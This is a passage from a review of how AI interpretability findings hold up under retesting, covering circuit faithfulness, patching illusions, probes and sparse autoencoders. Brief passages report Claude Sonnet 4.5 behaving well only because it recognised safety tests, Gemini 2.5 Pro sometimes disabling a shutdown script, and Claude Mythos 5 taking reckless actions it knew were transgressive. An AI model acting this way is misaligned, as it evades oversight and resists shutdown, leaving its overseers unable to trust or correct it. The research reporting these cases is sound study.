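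### How much does the score depend on the test?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored this circuit with other reasonable procedures:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
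| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |

The circuit specifies both connections and token positions, so the procedure that keeps both matches the original claim most closely. It gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. The circuit therefore probably leaves out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a circuit that scored 348%.

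The result even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's score gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. The percentages for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

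Some of these disagreements have no right answer. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were generated by a program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Three automated search methods seemed to make mistakes on two such models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined using the same kind of replacement as the search.

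These results qualify the 87% figure, which holds for one defensible procedure among several.

### Does a better score mean a better circuit?

A score that depends on the procedure could still help researchers choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as the similarity between its output probabilities and the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, in one task, a correct answer).

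The study ran four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When it replaced removed activations with ones from other prompts, the circuit with the worse answers scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The loss in those pairs was usually small, averaging 1 to 2 percentage points. Faithfulness was much less reliable when the study set removed activations to zero. The worse circuit then scored higher in 38% to 44% of pairs, with average losses of up to 12 points.

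Geng and colleagues suspected that removing the rest of the model gives the remaining components unusual inputs, which some circuits happen to tolerate better than others. They took 100 pairs of circuits in which faithfulness had favoured the worse circuit, and searched for original activations outside the circuits to restore. In 96 pairs, restoring them made faithfulness favour the better circuit, including on new prompts. The search could try up to 50 sets of activations per pair, which made success easier.

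A circuit can also match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. In one small model with a known mechanism, the true circuit agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers, while circuits found by one search method agreed on 100%. Published circuits also vary widely in how often they match the full model. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer 99% of the time, but a circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time.

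A circuit claim also describes what each head does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". In 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They found more support for the head groups in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Swapping weights between two heads generally changed the model's output less if both came from the same group.

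### Can patching a direction create a mechanism?

Researchers can also patch something smaller than a whole component. In subspace patching, they copy only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction v, of length 1:

new activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Here b is the original activation and a comes from another run. If the output changes as though some property had been copied, it is tempting to conclude that v is how the model represents that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can be wrong:

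1. The patch works only if the two runs differ along v and a change along v can affect the output.
2. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A "disconnected" direction differs between the runs but affects nothing later in the model. A "dormant" direction could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.
3. A direction halfway between them has both properties.
4. Patching along it uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

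As a two-dimensional example, suppose later layers read only the second number of an activation, and let the activations in two runs be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching a's component along (1, 1)/√2 into b gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which will affect the output, although it was 0 in both original runs.

MLP layers have plenty of room for such misleading directions. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before compression are disconnected from the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in an MLP layer that contributes little to the indirect-object circuit. They also showed that patching a fact along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. The edit may therefore open a dormant pathway, which could explain why ROME works in layers where causal tracing does not locate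 the fact. They do not reject subspace patching altogether, and they found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks.

To test whether a direction is misleading, they remove its disconnected part and patch again. If the effect mostly disappears, the original effect depended on that part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that this test can reject a correct direction. They use a network with three hidden numbers:

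hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a correct direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. But part of this direction is disconnected, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives only 1.8, so the direction fails.

However, the example's result depends on whether the remainder, which is shorter than length 1, is rescaled. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it, and they expect this to make the failure worse. Instead, rescaling gives an output of exactly 5, so the direction passes. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider misleading in this network also passes after rescaling, so the network is too simple to show whether the test works.

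Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. The patches in MLP layers shifted the scores but switched the model's answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues say their own studies routinely achieve much higher rates, about 85% in one example, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything.

The two teams agree on the algebra but disagree about what to call the result. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the geometry of the model's representations that a good method should discover. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related reading, in which the layer contains two representations that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every relevant MLP layer would contain such a pair. On either view, a successful patch is not enough to show that the model normally uses the direction. A similar caution applies to the attention-head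 result, since random heads steered a model as well as chosen ones.

### Second teams that found different algorithms

In very small networks, researchers can try to describe the complete algorithm. One popular task is modular addition, which works like a clock face: with 12 hours, 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained on this task places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. This requires multiplication, because

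cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that some similar networks use another algorithm, which averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The midpoint between 8 and 7 is at 225° and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is at 45°, so both are on the same line through the centre. The same is true of any two pairs with the same sum, so the network can work out the answer from the line.

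The midpoint between opposite numbers, such as 11 and 5, is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. A network that averages should therefore be less certain about pairs that are nearly opposite, while one that adds angles should not. An averaging network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Small changes to a network's design could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks used both. The original description still holds for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but not for every network that learns the task.

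Group multiplication is a more general task, such as combining two ways of reordering five cards into one. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues found instead, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), that networks track partial facts, such as where one card ends up. If the first reordering moves card 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 2, the combination moves card 1 to place 2. Enough such facts determine the answer.

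This conflict is harder to resolve than the one over modular addition, where different networks used different algorithms. A pattern of weights that tracks one card can also be written as a sum of entries from the matrices in the first account, so finding those entries in the weights is compatible with both explanations.

### Recent replications

The rhyme-planning study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, and changing them affected the rhyme only when the change was made there. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a different word made the next line end in that word 70% of the time.

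In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme. As in the original, the intervention worked at only one position, but that position was the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, instead of the earlier line break. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the pattern across positions mostly shows where any intervention has the most influence. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

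Jacopin found no concentration of rhyme features at the line break. When the models had to write the whole line, injecting a word at the line break usually made that word the first in the line (703 of 720 lines in one case) but did not redirect the rhyme. A further test on Gemma 2 2B used no features and instead replaced the entire line-break activation with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

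These results do not overturn the finding about Claude, which is a much larger model. Jacopin also had to choose features by the words they promote, while Anthropic traced them from a particular completion. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen have reported that rhyme planning in Qwen3 models becomes stronger with size, so the smallest models may not plan this way.

Model size also mattered in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), which repeated a 2024 study by Francesco Ortu and colleagues. The study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". The replication confirmed that a few attention heads largely determine the answer in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. Adjusting two heads in GPT-2 raised the share of factual answers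 from 5% to 46%, but similar changes in Llama 3.1 8B raised it only from 15% to 22%.

The prompts explained part of the original result. Over half came from two categories, cars and electronics, and many contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Turning the second sentence of each prompt into a question raised GPT-2's share of factual answers to 50% without any change to the heads, probably because the model could no longer just repeat the first sentence.

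*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on a circuit that researchers already knew. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. These are sparse dictionaries whose features can contribute to every later MLP output. Goodfire gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year.

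The method found features that promote larger numbers, as earlier work had. But one of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. The earlier study had found neurons that depended more consistently on the starting year. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

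### Reruns by AI agents

In *The Story is Not the Science*, human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check each of 30 interpretability projects. An AI agent checked the same projects by reading the reports, running the code and testing whether the findings applied to new cases. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had identified, plus 51 they had missed.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code and conclusions were consistent. The failures included:

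- **Code that did not run:** one published repository contained an invalid notebook file.
- **Missing code:** another lacked the scripts for experiments reported in its paper.
- **Undisclosed choices:** the acronym study, whose correlation score came out differently when rerun, had calculated it on only the first 20 examples.
- **Unsupported conclusions:** a rerun of the indirect-object study said its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

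These percentages do not describe published research in general. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs.

The unsupported conclusion may have come from memory, because the indirect-object circuit is famous enough to appear in training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, and it listed specific heads and their roles. In their main experiment, an agent based on the same model investigated six published circuits and often reached explanations similar to the published ones. Its accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell when they heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. But moderate scrambling made little difference, so it is unclear how much of its agreement with the published roles came from the experiments.

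## What patterns recur when findings are qualified or overturned?

Many of the problems with CCS, ROME and sparse autoencoders had already appeared in older interpretability methods. Four debates from 2018 to 2021 show how researchers found them.

### Four precedents

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Researchers often judged these maps by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and by training networks on shuffled labels. A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both tests. Maps from gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised, and they looked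 much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image. For a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, this gives the map (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). A black pixel has the value 0, so its map value is 0 whatever the weights are. The outline of a white digit on a black background therefore still appears on the map when the weights are random.

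The test is weak when each image contains a single object, because a good map and an edge detector would both trace that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp, which had failed the earlier test, passed this one.

A similar debate concerned attention weights, which many researchers presented as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in sequence and then takes a weighted average over its words. One network scored a film review 0.01, meaning very negative, with much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. The networks' original weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's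 importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak agreement but disputed their argument from alternative weights. On two news datasets, networks that had to weight all words equally did about as well as normal ones, so changing the weights on those datasets could not show much. Jain and Wallace also chose the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

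Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to closely match an original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, though the alternative weights worked as well on one of the four datasets. Akula and Zhu (2022) later ran experiments with people in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* and concluded that attention does not work as an explanation, even on tasks where it agrees well with other measures of importance.

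The third debate was about probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

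| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second is also very good at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

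Researchers have criticised this control too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe ranked last on selectivity but first on the paper's other evidence.

A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50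 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, it responded to historical events, and in novels to sentences such as one about a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined averaged 2.5 different apparent meanings.

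Two annotators who did not know how the sentences had been chosen both found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen using neurons and 82% of those chosen using random directions, but in only 14% of those drawn at random. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common.

### Tests that a false claim could pass

The easiest problem to fix is a missing baseline. A random baseline, such as Roger's random probes for CCS, shows how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. Comparing a new method with a simple baseline, as was done for sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes, shows whether it improves on existing methods.

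*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. To run the test, a researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

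With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any layer. Random layers can pass on clues already present in words like "terrible", so the probes' accuracy is not evidence of something BERT learned. BERT may still contain the information.

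Lenient scoring can also make a method look better than it is. It inflated the scores of edited models, because evaluators stopped their output at the right point, and of CCS probes, because researchers used test labels to choose the probes' sign. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the behaviour that the claim is about, such as a complete answer, and checking what a useless method would score under the same rules.

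A method can also succeed because the feature it is meant to find is the most prominent one in the test data. CCS did well on film reviews until Farquhar and colleagues added random words, and a sparse autoencoder feature for "living room" worked until Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The remedy is to include examples that distinguish the intended feature from the most likely alternatives, such as true sentences containing "not" for a truth probe, or texts from several sources for a neuron.

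Some findings hold on average but not for individual cases. Causal tracing and ROME both worked best in similar layers on average, but Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two for individual facts. A milder example comes from the attention debate, where shuffling the attention weights usually changed predictions little but changed them a lot for patients whom the network classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records settled the answer. Researchers can catch these exceptions by comparing results for each item before averaging.

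### Conclusions that need different evidence

Sometimes an experiment is sound but supports a different claim from the one researchers drew from it. Causal tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, but researchers took it as a guide to which weights to change. An edited model that completes one sentence with a new fact may be unable to use that fact elsewhere. A good check is to test a prediction that follows only from the stronger claim, as Hase and colleagues did for causal tracing.

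Another mistake is to assume that the first solution found is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A (with B set to 0) reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally faithful and equally small, so neither criterion gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

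An intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidates.

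Some findings are qualified because rival explanations fit the evidence equally well. In Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), every labelling of the questions can have zero loss. The claim that truthfulness is located in a few attention heads has the same problem, since random heads sometimes worked just as well. Researchers can look for rival explanations by changing the random seed, the location or the direction. If several do equally well and no experiment separates them, any of them could be right.

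An effect can also be real while its explanation is wrong. CCS often finds correct answers, but PCA's similar results show that the CCS loss is not the main reason. ROME edits facts even at layers where causal tracing does not locate them. Researchers can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the effect remains.

### Looking for the wrong variables

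Unlike the problems so far, poorly chosen variables can make a finding look weaker than it is. The labels "black" and "white" made Othello-GPT's board representation seem nonlinear, and choosing autoencoder features by the texts that activate them made steering look less effective.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "misspecification" for cases where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly. A pattern in the failures may point to a better description. Nanda's linear probes for piece colour in Othello-GPT worked only if trained separately for each player's turns, which suggested that the model represents pieces as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that information is missing. But a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that fits by luck, so the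 new description needs its own test, such as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and checking whether its predicted moves change to match.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main problem behind each result. Several cases had more than one.

| Claim | Main problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guided BackProp maps show what a network learned | No random baseline | Qualified: depends on the images |
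| Attention weights explain a prediction | Other weights can give the same prediction | Qualified |
| An accurate probe shows that a model represents grammar | No random baseline | Qualified: depends on the probe |
| BERT's neuron 221 represents questions about songs | One dataset | Overturned |
| CCS finds correct answers without labels | Truth was the most prominent feature | Qualified |
| Consistency singles out truth | Many solutions | Overturned |
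| Tracing a fact shows which layer to edit | Averages; evidence for a different claim | Overturned |
| ROME changes the targeted completion | None | Confirmed |
| ROME changes what a model knows | Lenient scoring; evidence for a different claim | Overturned, if knowing a fact includes using it |
| Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it | None | Confirmed |
| Othello-GPT's board representation is nonlinear | Wrong variables | Overturned |
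| Sparse probes generalise better than dense ones | No simple baseline | Overturned |
| High explanation scores show that features come from training | No random baseline | Overturned |
| Autoencoder features steer poorly | Wrong way of choosing features | Qualified |
| The indirect-object circuit is 87% faithful | Score depends on the procedure; averages | Qualified |

### Do observations survive better than interpretations?

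In these cases, the original results usually replicate. Roger confirmed that one CCS probe can work across many datasets, and Park and Jo found the average causal tracing pattern in other models. The claims that failed were interpretations of these results, such as that consistency identifies truth or that tracing shows where to edit a model.

Observations hold up better than interpretations partly because an observation describes only the models and data tested, while an interpretation also covers untested cases and so can fail in more ways. Many retests also use the original model, which gives the observation little chance to fail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too.

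Some observations turned out to be artifacts or failed to replicate. Gupta and colleagues traced the sudden collapses after ROME edits to an error in the code. Kantamneni and colleagues' sparse probes seemed to outperform the alternatives on some datasets with noisy labels, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of Alice's implied opinion on CCS in smaller models.

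Othello-GPT is an exception, because later work both strengthened and simplified the interpretation that the model represents the board.

Later work can also weaken a criticism, since a retest can have the same faults as the study it criticises. Guided BackProp passed a revised version of the test it had failed. Wu and colleagues argue that the misleading directions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated them.

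### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Seven of the 15 claims in the table were overturned, but the share of all interpretability findings that are wrong could be different, because researchers tend to test findings that are famous, look doubtful or both. They are selective because testing an interpretation takes a lot of time and effort, which Sharkey and colleagues say has made it hard for researchers to validate their hypotheses properly.

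Suppose a field has 1,000 findings and 100 are wrong. Researchers retest 50 of the wrong ones, because these look suspicious, and 45 of the 900 sound ones. If every retest is accurate, 50 of the 95 retested findings fail (53%), although only 10% of all findings are wrong.

The bias could also go the other way, with obscure findings wrong more often than famous ones. A famous finding has usually had many careful readers, while an obscure one may have had none, and a study is hard to rerun when its code is missing.

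*The Story is Not the Science* reports high failure rates, but many of the failures came from problems such as missing packages or models that would not load, which reveal little about whether a conclusion is true.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to retest a random sample of published findings. They would also have to decide which models to use. Trott points out that interpretability researchers want to draw conclusions about language models in general but have no clear principles for choosing a representative sample.

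Missing baselines may seem more common than other problems partly because they are easier to detect. Random baselines are quick to run, and some need only one extra run of the network, while finding better variables or a rival mechanism can take months.

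## How did each episode change what researchers believe and do?

Researchers rarely announce that they have changed their minds, so most of the evidence is indirect. The clearest evidence comes from the few researchers who have stated how confident they are in a method. Some teams have changed what they work on, which takes enough effort that they probably had a good reason, but that reason may not have been a failed replication. Later papers show which methods remain in use, but researchers may keep a method out of habit or only as a baseline.

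### Contrast-Consistent Search

When Farquhar and colleagues published their criticism of CCS in December 2023, five of the six authors also polled themselves. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of label-free consistency methods in general.

The authors had found CCS exciting and spent a lot of time trying to use it to build a deception detector, which would compare what CCS found in a model with what the model said. A moderator of the Alignment Forum, where the authors discussed their results, knew of dozens of other people who had wanted to start research in this direction. The authors described their change of view as a return to what they had believed before CCS, that a full solution to finding a model's knowledge is somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible". They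 gave no figures for their earlier confidence, so we can't tell how far it fell.

They also reported an experiment in which they had expected CCS to pick up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but it mostly produced inconsistent and inaccurate predictions. Most of them still gave their original hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%, all lower than before. They made these estimates before Laurito and colleagues failed, the following year, to reproduce the effect of Alice's implied opinion.

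Another reader, looking back at Scott Emmons's comparison of CCS with PCA, wrote that the CCS loss function had had "some mystique". This reader had hoped that building the properties of truth into a loss could reveal what a model believes, and lost much of that hope on learning that PCA did nearly as well. This is one person's recollection, but the loss function was the part of the method that people had found exciting.

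Research on the problem CCS was meant to solve continued after the method itself fell out of favour. Canavan and colleagues, who include Fabien Roger, still want ways to get accurate answers where human labels are unreliable, and they still test CCS alongside PCA, prompting and probes trained on easy tasks. For their probes, they chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems. Their baselines include random probes, as Burns had agreed later work should. However, they still need labels to choose the sign of each label-free probe, because they pick the sign that gives the higher AUROC.

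### Causal tracing and editing

Practice has changed less here than the evidence suggests it should. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit facts in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT and use causal tracing to choose the layers. They choose layers 3 to 10, where blocking the MLP outputs reduces the tracing effect much more than blocking attention does. Yet in their list of limitations, they cite Hase and colleagues and accept that tracing does not reliably find the best layer to edit.

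They also tried MEMIT on eight ranges of layers, using the same 1,000 facts each time. This comparison directly measures what the trace was supposed to predict, so the trace isn't needed to choose layers. Park and Jo likewise chose their layers by trying out edits, while *Moir* still relies on tracing. These are too few papers to establish what most researchers do, but the criticism has not ended the practice. Tracing probably persists partly because edits work at many layers, so a rough choice is usually good enough.

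Friedman and Song also use editing for a new purpose. They edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome so that they can see which features of a sparse dictionary change, in the hope that these features carry the fact. After the edit, features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and rival popes appeared, while features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared.

This argument infers a location from an edit, which Wang and Veitch had warned about. For example, one feature was among the highest-ranked in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts, and it was in the layers that MEMIT had changed. Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects the edit itself, and advise readers to discount such features.

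### Othello

Othello-GPT at first seemed to be a counterexample to the view that models represent concepts as directions. After Nanda's reanalysis, researchers commonly cited it as evidence for that view. Martin Wattenberg, who had expected a nonlinear representation, co-wrote both the 2023 paper that established the linear one and a 2026 study that built on it.

Later researchers, including Karvonen and Chawla et al., have used the result as a starting point for their own probes. The result is also a reason to doubt other apparent counterexamples, which may also be due to the wrong labels. But it comes from one small network, so it doesn't show that every concept in a language model has a direction.

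The phrase "world model" has become less persuasive. Vafa and colleagues' tests and the LessWrong study of local rules convinced some researchers that the model lacks a complete set of general rules. Researchers now disagree mostly about how the model computes the board and what else it can do with it, rather than whether it represents the board.

Nanda now also sets a higher standard for studies of toy models and GPT-2 Small than for studies of frontier models, as he and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They are concerned that researchers can too easily spend their time on quirks that will not generalise.

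### Why DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders

The largest documented change of direction concerns sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on them. They found their own results on harmful requests disheartening, but would not have changed direction because of those results alone. Other groups had by then reported poor results for classification, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The few favourable comparisons mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression.

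The team reasoned that one failure is weak evidence against autoencoders, because nobody knows which tasks suit them best. But the team also argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, researchers should not have had such trouble finding tasks where autoencoders beat simpler methods. The heavy investment in autoencoders had made most sense when they seemed like they might transform the field, so the team speculated that the field had over-invested.

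In the announcement, the team said it still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures in models, and it had used them to find flaws in its own data. It also saw some promise in auditing, in generating hypotheses about text, and in unlearning for image-generating models. It acknowledged that telling a fundamental flaw from a fixable one is extremely hard. It could imagine returning to autoencoders if someone made significant progress on the core problems, and it recommended work on those problems over further small gains in reconstruction.

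The team planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason in writing, and how models differ before and after training. It was also surprised by how well ordinary linear probes worked, and suggested using them to monitor models with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* later developed that idea.

### Should practical tasks decide?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalizes this lesson by recommending that researchers test their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and now think they made "significant tactical errors". They had measured how well autoencoders rebuild activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned far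 more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

Their main example is from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but only because it had learned to recognise the tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than the simple vector.

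Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. They read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths task took priority over shutting down. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

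The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, much as Peng and colleagues do. However, the team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study will do better by building a dataset for it.

Nanda also has doubts about the field's larger goal. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The DeepMind team says more cautiously that near-complete reverse-engineering seems far out of reach but may still succeed with enough time and investment.

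One commenter objected to the policy, arguing that researchers can almost never say in advance what a major breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. Another, a longtime critic of the field, welcomed the change but thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that once researchers judge their work by both understanding and task performance, they pursue the performance score at the expense of understanding.

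Nanda's team at DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They want some of it to continue, but think too many researchers choose it because they enjoy it. Lindsey departs somewhat from their advice, exploring a question freely with features, probes and steering, and using a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end. Nanda's team calls Lindsey's group unusually successful at this kind of research. Both groups test their results, and they differ mostly in when they do so.

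### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders after DeepMind's announcement, increasingly to investigate new models. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, the company tried autoencoder features as "practical tools". It did the same with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

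Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview covered large-scale monitoring of activations during training and an analysis of what Anthropic called features for "transgressive action". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, lists other features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware they were transgressive.

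By September the main tool had changed. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis with natural language autoencoders and does not mention sparse ones. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had introduced the method in May. It works in two steps:

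1. One language model turns an activation into a written description.
2. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

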